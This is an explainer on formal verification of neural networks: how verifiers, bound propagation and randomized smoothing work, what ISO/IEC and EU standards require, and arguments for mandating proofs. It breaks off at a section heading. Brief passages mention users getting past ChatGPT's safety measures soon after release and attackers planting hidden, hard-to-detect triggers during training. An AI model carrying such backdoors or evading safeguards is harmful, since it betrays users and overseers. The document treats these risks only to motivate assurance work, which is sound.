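# Should standards require formal verification of neural networks?

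## What formal verification of a neural network proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a precise specification. For a neural network, this means proving that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always halts and returns the right number. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to neural networks of practical interest, proving several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Researchers have held a yearly competition between programs that produce such proofs since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,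 2026) reports on the latest round. People disagree about whether safety standards should require these proofs, and much of the disagreement is about what a proof establishes and what it leaves open.

### From testing to proof

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. A network that sorts inputs into classes is called a classifier, and its prediction is the class with the highest score.

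A neural network has layers of simple units called neurons between its input and output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a finite set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary but very long formula.

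An engineer can read every number in a trained network and still not know how the network behaves away from its training examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, describes the best-known example of this problem. In a great many trained networks, changes to the input that are too small to see or hear can change the predicted class. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a tester who adds random noise to images will mostly miss them.

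A test establishes a network's output for one input. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels, and a tester wants to know whether small changes in brightness can alter its reading of a particular 7. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to try, or about 10^236. The tester can instead use an algorithm to search for a change that alters the reading, but if the search fails, such a change may still exist. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to withstand the known ones.

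A proof covers every input in the set at once. For example, we can prove that x² + 1 is positive for every real x without testing individual values. This is harder for a neural network because its formula may contain millions of terms, and each ReLU adds a kink.

### Properties and local robustness

A *property* is the precise statement to be proved, and it has two parts: a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and ψ the condition, the statement is

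for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Albarghouthi gives several examples of properties to verify. A robot's controller should never choose "right" when there is an obstacle on the right. A network that predicts a pendulum's motion should never predict a state with more energy than the current one. An image classifier that labels a photograph "dog" should give the same label to every slightly brighter or darker version of it.

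Each of these covers only a fragment of good behaviour that people know how to write down, so none of them proves that the network is correct. Turing could compare his program with the mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network to recognise one.

The fragment that researchers have studied most is *local robustness*: the network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of one given input. For an input x and a distance ε, the property is

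for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the predicted class of x′ equals the predicted class of x.

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, and the choice of measure changes what the property means. One common measure takes the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 at once. Another is Euclidean distance, under which a large change to a few pixels can use up the same allowance as a small change to many. According to Cohen and colleagues, a Euclidean distance of 1.0 in a colour photograph is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that proofs based on these distances are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture.

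Local robustness is a property of a single input, so a proof for one photograph does not cover the next. The proof also shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues stress, if the network is confidently wrong at x, the proof guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, build correctness into the definition by requiring every nearby input to receive the true label of x, so a misclassified input fails at once. Another way to account for correctness is to report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also come with a proof of local robustness. This figure can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and it falls as ε grows.

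### Verifiers and their three answers

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every input in the specified set. "Violated" comes with a *counterexample*, a specific input that breaks the property. "Unknown" means the verifier reached no conclusion, either because its method was too coarse or because it ran out of time. The network may well satisfy the property even when the answer is "unknown".

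An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. When two tools disagreed in the 2026 competition, the organisers, Ladner and colleagues, accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied a counterexample that worked when they ran it themselves. An answer of "proved" has no check this simple, so confidence in it depends on the verifier, which is software and can contain errors.

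A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "proved" when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. For safety purposes, soundness still matters more than completeness, because an "unknown" wastes effort while a false "proved" may put a dangerous product into service. The competition's scoring reflects this: a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

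Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In practice, this means a complete verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. On a large network, a verifier that is complete in theory may still reach its time limit and return "unknown".

### A worked example

Consider a network with one input x, two neurons and one output:

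y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose a network's input x ranges over [0, 1], and the property to verify is that its output y is never negative. A tester might try x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, find no negative output, and still not know whether an input between those points produces one.

A verifier can pass the whole interval [0, 1] through the network instead of a single number x. If x lies in [0, 1], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] too. The quantity x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves [0, 0.5]. The verifier gets a lower bound on y by subtracting the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first, and an upper bound by subtracting the smallest value of the second from the largest value of the first, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. This interval contains every output the network can produce, but it also contains negative numbers,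 so the verifier returns "unknown".

This step uses *bound propagation*, which computes, layer by layer, limits within which every neuron's value must lie. The version with plain intervals needs the least computation but gives the loosest limits. It went wrong here because it treated the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The output −0.5 could arise only if x were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Albarghouthi gives an even simpler example, a network that computes x − x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1].

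One remedy is to divide the question. Split the input set at 0.5 and repeat the calculation on each half:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |

Neither half allows a negative output, and together the halves make up the whole set, so the verifier returns "proved". The bounds on the upper half are still loose, since y equals 0.5 everywhere on it, but they are tight enough to rule out a negative output.

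This method is called *branch and bound*. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are inconclusive, it splits the problem and computes bounds again on each part. It discards each part once it has proved the property there, and stops when no parts are left or it finds a counterexample. If the property had been y ≤ 0.4, the search would have ended in a counterexample such as x = 0.5, where y = 0.5.

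The other remedy is to use better bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a widely used method called CROWN, which bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants and so keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, ReLU(x) equals x because x is never negative, and ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above the line 0.5x on [0, 1]. Hence y is at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative, so the proof succeeds without splitting.

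Tighter bounds help more in deeper networks, because looseness in one layer's bounds carries over to the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing the tighter bounds with plain intervals at some of the inner layers of test networks. In the two-layer network, where no inner layer needed the substitution, the final bounds did not change beyond rounding error. They shifted by a few units in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer network. All of these bounds were sound, but bounds as wide as those for the six-layer network seldom prove anything.

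Where a verifier splits also matters. Take the property y ≤ 0.5, which is true because the maximum of y is exactly 0.5. On a piece of width w in the upper half, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so a verifier that keeps halving the input gets closer to 0.5 but never proves the property. Splitting on whether the second neuron is active works better. When it is active, y equals x − (x − 0.5), which a method that keeps track of x reduces to exactly 0.5. When it is inactive, y equals x, which is at most 0.5. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, combines line-based bounds with branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developers' description of how it incorporates these splits into the bounds.

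### Exact proofs and high-probability guarantees

Solver-based methods, bound propagation and randomized smoothing produce different kinds of robustness guarantees. A solver-based method translates the network exactly into a system of constraints, adds the claim that the property fails, and uses a general solving algorithm to check whether all the constraints can hold together. In the worked example, the solver would assume y < 0 and go through the on and off states of the two neurons. Every case ends in a contradiction, which proves the property. With n neurons there can be 2^n cases, and *Reluplex* is designed to avoid most of them. Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It remains sound but often returns "unknown", unless branch and bound is added to make it complete. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around the network and samples its behaviour, without analysing the inside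 of the network. It gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

Cohen and colleagues set out how smoothing works. Start from any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, the class that f returns most often on copies of x with random Gaussian noise of spread σ. If that class comes up with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

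R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for instance, R is about 1.16. The intuition is that a small deliberate change drowns in the much larger random noise.

The theorem is exact, but it relies on p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that the distance they reported was wrong. Over 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. The guarantee also applies only to g, not f, so a product has to run the smoothed version, with its repeated sampling, to benefit.

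Smoothing does, however, work with networks of any size and design. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. No exact method could handle that task in 2019. Researchers have since narrowed the gap by designing networks that are easier to certify exactly. If changing the input by a distance d can never move the vector of scores by more than L times d, the predicted class cannot change within a distance equal to the difference between the top two scores divided by L√2. This guarantee is exact and takes a single run of the network to compute. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks of this type with one to two billion parameters, but the method applies only to networks whose L is known and small.

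The property being proved can itself include a probability, which is easy to confuse with a proof that is valid only with some probability. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) present an algorithm that can prove with certainty that, for example, a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones, given an assumed distribution of applicants. They reserve the term "probably sound" for methods whose proofs are valid only with a chosen probability, and they argue that critical applications call for certainty. A smoothing certificate also holds only with a chosen probability, so it falls outside formal verification in the strict sense. A standard that asked for "guarantees" would have to specify whether such certificates count.

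### False assurance and the question for standards

A proof establishes one property of one network over one set of inputs. It applies to the network as the verifier represents it, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that this can differ from the program that runs in the product. The words "formally verified" on a data sheet don't convey these limits. A buyer might take them to mean that the network has no dangerous faults, when the engineers may have proved only that its answers on a thousand test images stay the same if the brightness changes slightly.

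*False assurance* is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports. Cullen and colleagues warn that their own field's talk of guarantees may persuade a company that it needs no other security measures. Their extreme example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It is correctly certified as robust at every point, but it recognises nothing. Even a correct proof can create false assurance if readers mistake the weak property it proves for a strong one.

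The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) already gives guidance on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks. This guidance helps those who have decided to use such methods. A *requirement* is a provision, usually worded with "shall", that a manufacturer must meet to claim conformity with a standard. Should a standard require such proofs for every product that contains a neural network?

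## What current standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published a method for formally verifying neural networks, but they have not required anyone to use it. How far a standard binds a manufacturer depends on its wording and on whether a law, contract or certification scheme refers to it.

### Grades of obligation

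ISO and IEC committees use certain verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can choose not to follow and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" means only that something is possible.

Within two pages, ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on formal methods for neural networks, uses four verbs of different strength. Its users *shall* define the network's set of possible inputs by clear attributes, and they *should* train the network on data representative of what it will encounter in use. They *may* compare models using a stability criterion, which is a rule for judging whether the output holds steady. The standard uses the weakest of the four verbs for proof, saying that users *can* check this criterion with formal methods.

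IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, requires engineers to give each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, where 4 allows the fewest dangerous failures. Its tables rate each technique at each level. In the 2010 edition, formal methods for specifying software have no recommendation at level 1, are "recommended" at levels 2 and 3, and are "highly recommended" at level 4. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to record its reasons and agree them with the assessor, so the term is weaker than "shall" but much stronger than "should". ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has similar tables and rates formal verification as "recommended", one step below the top rating, at its two highest risk levels. The committees wrote these ratings for ordinary programs, whose intended behaviour engineers can specify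 in advance.

Aviation regulators tend to set an objective, publish an acceptable way of meeting it, and let applicants propose another. They can therefore accept formal verification in place of other evidence. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods for airborne software, lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs but does not require them to. By contrast, the British defence standard Def Stan 00-55 made formal methods compulsory for safety-critical software in the 1990s.

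### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ISO standards are voluntary by default, but a buyer can write one into a purchase contract, and a supplier that ignores it is then in breach. A certification body can audit companies against a standard, and customers or insurers can reject products that lack the certificate. A law can also make a standard compulsory or reward those who follow it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that match the Act's articles. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities take the company to have met the matching legal duty unless there is evidence that it has not. Following the standard is formally voluntary, and a company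 can show by other means that it obeys the law, but it then has to build and defend the whole case itself. Many companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard.

This system has only begun to work. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. That standard covers how a company organises its work. The Act, which legislators amended in 2026, will take full effect in 2028, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Standards committees therefore have unusual influence over what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's Ombudswoman,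 Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the committees' work more transparent.

### ISO/IEC 24029-2: how to verify, if you verify

The most specific standard on the subject is part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Part 1 surveys techniques for assessing robustness, and part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in ISO's project list in June 2026. In the original proposal for part 2, the ISO/IEC committee argued that statistics and experiments can provide a first framework for validation, while formal methods can prove strong properties over whole sets of inputs. Engineers who wanted such proofs needed guidance on which property to choose, how to express it mathematically and which method to use.

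The published standard keeps to that narrow scope and covers four kinds of property:

- *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. Local robustness is the best-known case.
- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.
- *Relevance* is the ranking of inputs by how strongly each affects the output.
- *Reachability* concerns whether a system can ever get into a given set of states in a given environment.

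The ISO/IEC text states that a local property covers only one sample input. Its example is a photograph of a car that the network must still label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are harder to specify. They are most practical in systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input, unlike a single pixel, has a meaning, so engineers can state its range of valid values.

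The engineer builds a formal model of everything the network can do, states the requirement mathematically, and then applies a solver or another formal method, which has the same three possible answers as any verifier. Later chapters apply these methods across a product's life, from design, when engineers check how well the network separates its classes, to operation, when they check whether its robustness has changed.

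The introduction acknowledges that formal methods can have scalability problems but says they are "still applicable to all types of neural networks". This is a weak claim, because running a verifier on a large network counts as applying a formal method even if the verifier times out. The introduction is more careful about how proof relates to other evidence. It says that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving this requires formal analysis, so formal methods "can be complementary to other methods".

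The standard does not require manufacturers to verify their networks. Its requirements apply only to people who use its method, so a company that only tests its networks breaks none of them. Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must state a stability property. A stability criterion must specify the input and output values it covers. Anyone who uses such criteria to compare two networks must make sure that both perform the same task and that the criterion covers the same set of inputs and proves the same objective for each.

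The closest thing to a general call for verification is a sentence that recommends a stability criterion for any decision-making by a neural network, such as classification. It only recommends the criterion and does not ask for formal methods, which "can" check it.

If a buyer's contract required conformity with ISO/IEC 24029-2 without qualification, the supplier would in effect have to use formal methods, since the standard describes nothing else to conform to. The supplier could skip them if the contract required conformity only "where formal methods are used".

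The committee also changed the text between the 2022 draft and the final version, both of which ISO/IEC have made partly public. In the draft's introduction, the committee promised "recommendations and requirements" on the use of formal methods, but it dropped that phrase from the published introduction. Elsewhere it made the wording stricter, changing "needs to be" to "shall be" in a statement that a domain is to be determined by clear attributes.

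Other changes look like slips. The draft defined a *model* as the formal expression of a theory, but the published standard gives that definition to *model checking*, a verification technique. The draft also explained sensitivity as responding to informative changes in the input. In the published note, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output in response to such changes, which contradicts the definition above it. Errors like these do little harm in a guide that engineers read with judgement, but they would cause trouble in a text that a court or auditor had to apply word for word.

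### Who wrote it

Arnault Ioualalen, the editor of the whole 24029 series, is chief executive of Numalis, a French company that sells Saimple, a tool for analysing the robustness of neural networks. In its product text, Numalis tells customers that Saimple helps them meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 24029-2 because Ioualalen edited the standard.

So at least one tool vendor had a central role. That is common in technical standards, because the people who understand a new technique well enough to write about it often sell it. National standards bodies also voted on the draft between July and October 2022, so the editor did not decide alone. Ioualalen is also editing the part on statistical methods, so the series does not present proof as the only way to assess robustness. The published text does not require anyone to verify anything, so it creates no captive market. The conflict of interest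 would matter much more if a later standard made the method compulsory, because the company's product would then meet a legal requirement that its chief executive had helped to define.

### ISO/IEC 42119-3: proof as one option

A second document, Part 3 of the series on testing AI, covers AI systems in general. It deals with "verification and validation analysis", which it divides into formal methods, simulation and evaluation (statistical analysis, benchmarks and similar measurements). It is meant to become a technical specification, a type of document ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing. National bodies voted on a final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. The ISO/IEC record shows a second final draft in February 2026, and the document was still listed as a draft on an ISO/IEC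 sales page in August.

In the 2025 text, which is guidance, the committee states that an organisation "can" apply any of the three approaches, or any combination, depending on its needs and the nature of the system. The committee does not prescribe a single approach for all AI systems, and it states that these analyses complement testing. It does recommend simulation for AI systems that control physical machines, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. It also notes that the more thorough formal methods generally take more expertise.

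The draft also lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 with IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the railway standard EN 50128 as standards that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. That description fits the three older standards, which rate techniques by level of risk, better than it fits 24029-2, whose scope is how to use formal methods.

One piece of advice in the draft could produce false assurance. If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, the draft advises the user to strengthen the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs or both, and to repeat this until the solver reaches an answer. Strengthening the condition on the inputs shrinks the set of inputs that a proof covers. Suppose the solver cannot settle whether a classifier keeps its answer under all brightness changes of up to 10%. An engineer who follows the advice might cut the range to 2% and get a proof.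 The proof would be valid, but it would not cover changes between 2% and 10%, which were part of the original question. A standard that required a proof but let the manufacturer choose the property would reward narrowing the property in this way.

Standards for testing have developed faster. Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), came out in November and contains requirements as well as guidance.

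### Standards for safety functions, vehicles and aircraft

ISO/IEC TS 22440 could have more practical effect than either of these documents. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes the specification's first part as requirements on properties, processes, methods and architectures for AI in safety-related functions, for use alongside functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. All three parts were committee drafts in mid-2026, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the third, a set of worked examples, in April.

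ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend established vehicle safety practice to AI in cars. Manufacturers must argue from evidence that the AI is safe enough, but they choose much of that evidence themselves, and no general rule requires them to prove properties of their networks. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, is similar. It requires an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a particular verification technique.

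The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper sets objectives for the stability and robustness of trained models and treats formal methods as one possible way to meet them. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on a first set of proposed AI provisions.

### The European robustness standard

CEN and CENELEC are still drafting the standard most likely to gain legal force on this point, and it is the least settled. This "AI trustworthiness framework" is meant to answer the Commission's requests on robustness, accuracy, transparency, human oversight and record-keeping. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, says the framework is intended to give makers of high-risk systems the presumption of conformity.

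The committee has been rearranging the parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below that title describes transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the same part the title "Transparency". DIN also lists a separate part on accuracy, which began in August 2026. The robustness provisions are still in draft.

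Numalis expects the standards to favour its field. In a slide presentation, it says the framework sets robustness requirements and refers to the ISO/IEC 24029 series, and that its product Saimple ensures compliance with that series. This is a vendor's account of an unfinished text, though Numalis's chief executive contributes to the drafting.

If the final version refers to the series, the effect will depend on whether the reference is informative or normative. An informative reference only points readers to useful material, while a normative one turns some or all of the cited document into requirements of the citing standard. Even a normative reference to the whole series might let a manufacturer choose the statistical methods in part 3, which ISO/IEC circulated as a draft in December 2025. The existing guidance would become a duty to verify only if a clause named part 2 or proof itself.

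| Document | Status in late 2026 | Strength of wording on formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in August 2023 | "Shall" for those who use formal methods; no duty to use them |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Second final draft | "Can": an option beside simulation and evaluation |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Committee drafts | Not final; part 1 will set requirements on methods |
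| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | No general duty; evidence must support a safety argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | No general duty; evidence must support an assurance case |
| European aviation guidance on AI | Concept paper of 2024; proposed provisions followed in 2025 | One possible means of meeting an objective |
| Robustness standard for the EU AI Act | Draft | Not final; may refer to the ISO/IEC 24029 series |

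## The case for requiring formal verification

Current standards leave manufacturers largely free to choose their evidence. Researchers who favour formal verification think this is too lenient for products in which a network's mistake could kill someone, but most urge wider use of proof without asking for it to be required. The strongest case for a requirement therefore combines arguments from several authors, none of whom makes all of them.

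### The argument in outline

1. In some products, such as cars and medical devices, a wrong output from a neural network can cause death or serious injury.
2. Before selling such a product, its maker should have to show good grounds for high confidence that it is safe.
3. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, so tests alone cannot justify that confidence.
4. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set. Producing one also makes the developer write down what the network must do, can expose faults, and can give outsiders evidence they can check.
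5. Verifiers can prove properties that matter for safety, on the networks these products use and at a cost makers can bear, or will be able to once there is steady demand.
6. Many makers will not pay for proofs voluntarily, because competitors who skip them save money.

Therefore, standards for safety-critical products should require makers to formally verify the neural networks in them.

This conclusion does not cover every product that contains a neural network. A requirement to verify a network that recommends films, for example, would be much harder to defend. Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety- or security-critical uses. For less critical uses, they suggest diagnostic methods, which approximate a model's decisions to find problems in the model or its data.

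### Who wants proof to be compulsory

Few people argue that standards should require formal verification of neural networks. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call provable guarantees "essential" for critical decisions that a system makes on its own, but they do not ask standards bodies to require them. They also say that the tools need considerable scientific and methodological progress before developers will adopt them.

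*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which applies lessons from cybersecurity to language models, likewise calls formal methods essential where failure would be catastrophic. It cites NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and gets 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, compared with 15 to 50 in average professional code. These figures show what very careful engineering can achieve, but the paper does not say how much of the improvement came from proof.

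*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) comes closer to asking for a mandate. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of the Reluplex verifier. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. They want this evidence to include a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, and they want developers to keep testing as well.

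In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the clearest call for a mandate. They propose that all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware "would be mandated" to ensure that it runs only code that comes with a proof that it meets agreed safety standards. However, they expect that this code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of systems such as language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and AI tools then rewrite those algorithms as conventional software that can be verified. Their mandate would mostly replace powerful networks with other software, whereas the mandate considered here would require manufacturers to prove properties of the networks they sell. Explicit advocates of this second policy are hard to find.

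### Proofs cover inputs that tests miss

The first argument for a mandate is that no test campaign can try every input. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even this is weak evidence, because a car that failed at exactly that rate would still have about a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure. Its chance of completing three million would be about 5%.

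More test miles do not help if conditions change. Human drivers might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the test results would then no longer reflect real traffic. Tests also offer weak protection against people trying to cause a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker with access to the training process could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect and that testers would be very unlikely to find by chance.

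The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, similarly argues in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that testing will be "insufficiently reliable for certification" because AI systems may exploit situations beyond human experience. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, also calls traditional testing insufficient for modern machine learning, but it found that researchers had done little to validate formal methods in real-world use.

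Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This argument concerns proofs that exist in principle, so it does not apply when a verifier merely runs out of time.

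The coverage argument supports a mandate only if engineers can define input sets that contain the dangerous situations a product will actually meet.

### Developers have to say what the network must do

Formal verification requires developers to state the property they want to prove. Supporters see this as a benefit in itself, because other people can then read the property and object to it. By contrast, developers can test a network without defining safe behaviour, for example by measuring how often it agrees with human labels.

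The *guaranteed safe AI* programme of Dalrymple and colleagues is built around this idea. It has three components:

- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Verification needs a world model because a specification about harm concerns what happens after the network produces its output. Without one, engineers can prove that a braking network outputs "brake" for certain inputs, but not that the car stops in time. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover the rest of the car, the road, the weather and how other people might behave. While the car is in use, monitors would check whether the model's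 assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they do not.

World models can be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include that risk in the guarantee. Suppose engineers prove that a system stays safe for n steps in the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The probability that the system stays safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

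Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.0001 gives a guarantee of about 90%, and 0.00001 gives about 99%. A regulator who doubts the guarantee can ask where the value of ε came from. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the assumptions behind their risk estimates and regulators can challenge them.

Some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, are very hard to specify. Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has worked with other researchers to develop a verified AI programme that tries to get around this problem. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers first specify the behaviour of the whole system, which is often easier. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from any object, however its camera network classifies that object. Engineers then divide the proof into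 smaller proofs for each component. Where nobody can write a component's specification by hand, algorithms try to infer what that component must guarantee to the others. The verifier works with simplified models of the networks, and engineers use formal methods both during and after training.

A requirement would have this benefit only if engineers can write properties that capture a substantial part of what makes a product safe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how difficult this is for general-purpose systems. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of the world. Engineers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a system that optimises hard for the stand-in may satisfy it and still do harm.

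### Failed proofs reveal faults

Counterexamples can help engineers find and fix faults. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which changing a single pixel to green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. An engineer can feed such an input to the network, trace what went wrong and add similar cases to the training data. Verifiers have sometimes found such cases that extensive simulation had missed.

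A verifier can also measure how much an input can change without altering a network's decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a tool that searches for the smallest change that does alter it. For one photograph of a "keep right" sign, the tool proved that no change within a Euclidean distance of 1.463 could alter the label, and it found changes at a distance of about 3 that did. The smallest change that alters the label therefore lies between these two distances, and a longer search can narrow the gap.

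Finding a fault is only useful if someone can repair it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang say it is unclear how to repair a network that fails certification, and that repair may require expensive retraining. Retraining may also change the network's behaviour on many other inputs, unlike correcting one faulty line of code. This argument works only if verifiers return counterexamples often enough, instead of "unknown", and engineers can remove the faults without creating new ones.

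### Outsiders can check the evidence

A reader of a manufacturer's test report has to trust that the manufacturer chose fair tests and reported the failures. A *proof certificate*, a record of a proof that a separate and simpler program can check, could reduce the need for trust. Dalrymple and colleagues think such certificates could even help rival states cooperate, and compare them to the inspections and other checks that made several nuclear treaties possible.

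Tegmark and Omohundro stress that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a search may take enormous effort. By contrast, a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Since the check doesn't depend on who found the proof, a regulator could accept one from a company or AI system it does not trust.

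This would require neural network verifiers to produce certificates that an independent checker can process. Regulators would need a way to confirm that the certificate describes the network in the finished product, and they would still have to judge whether the property was worth proving, because a checker only confirms that the proof is valid.

### A mandate would create demand for better tools

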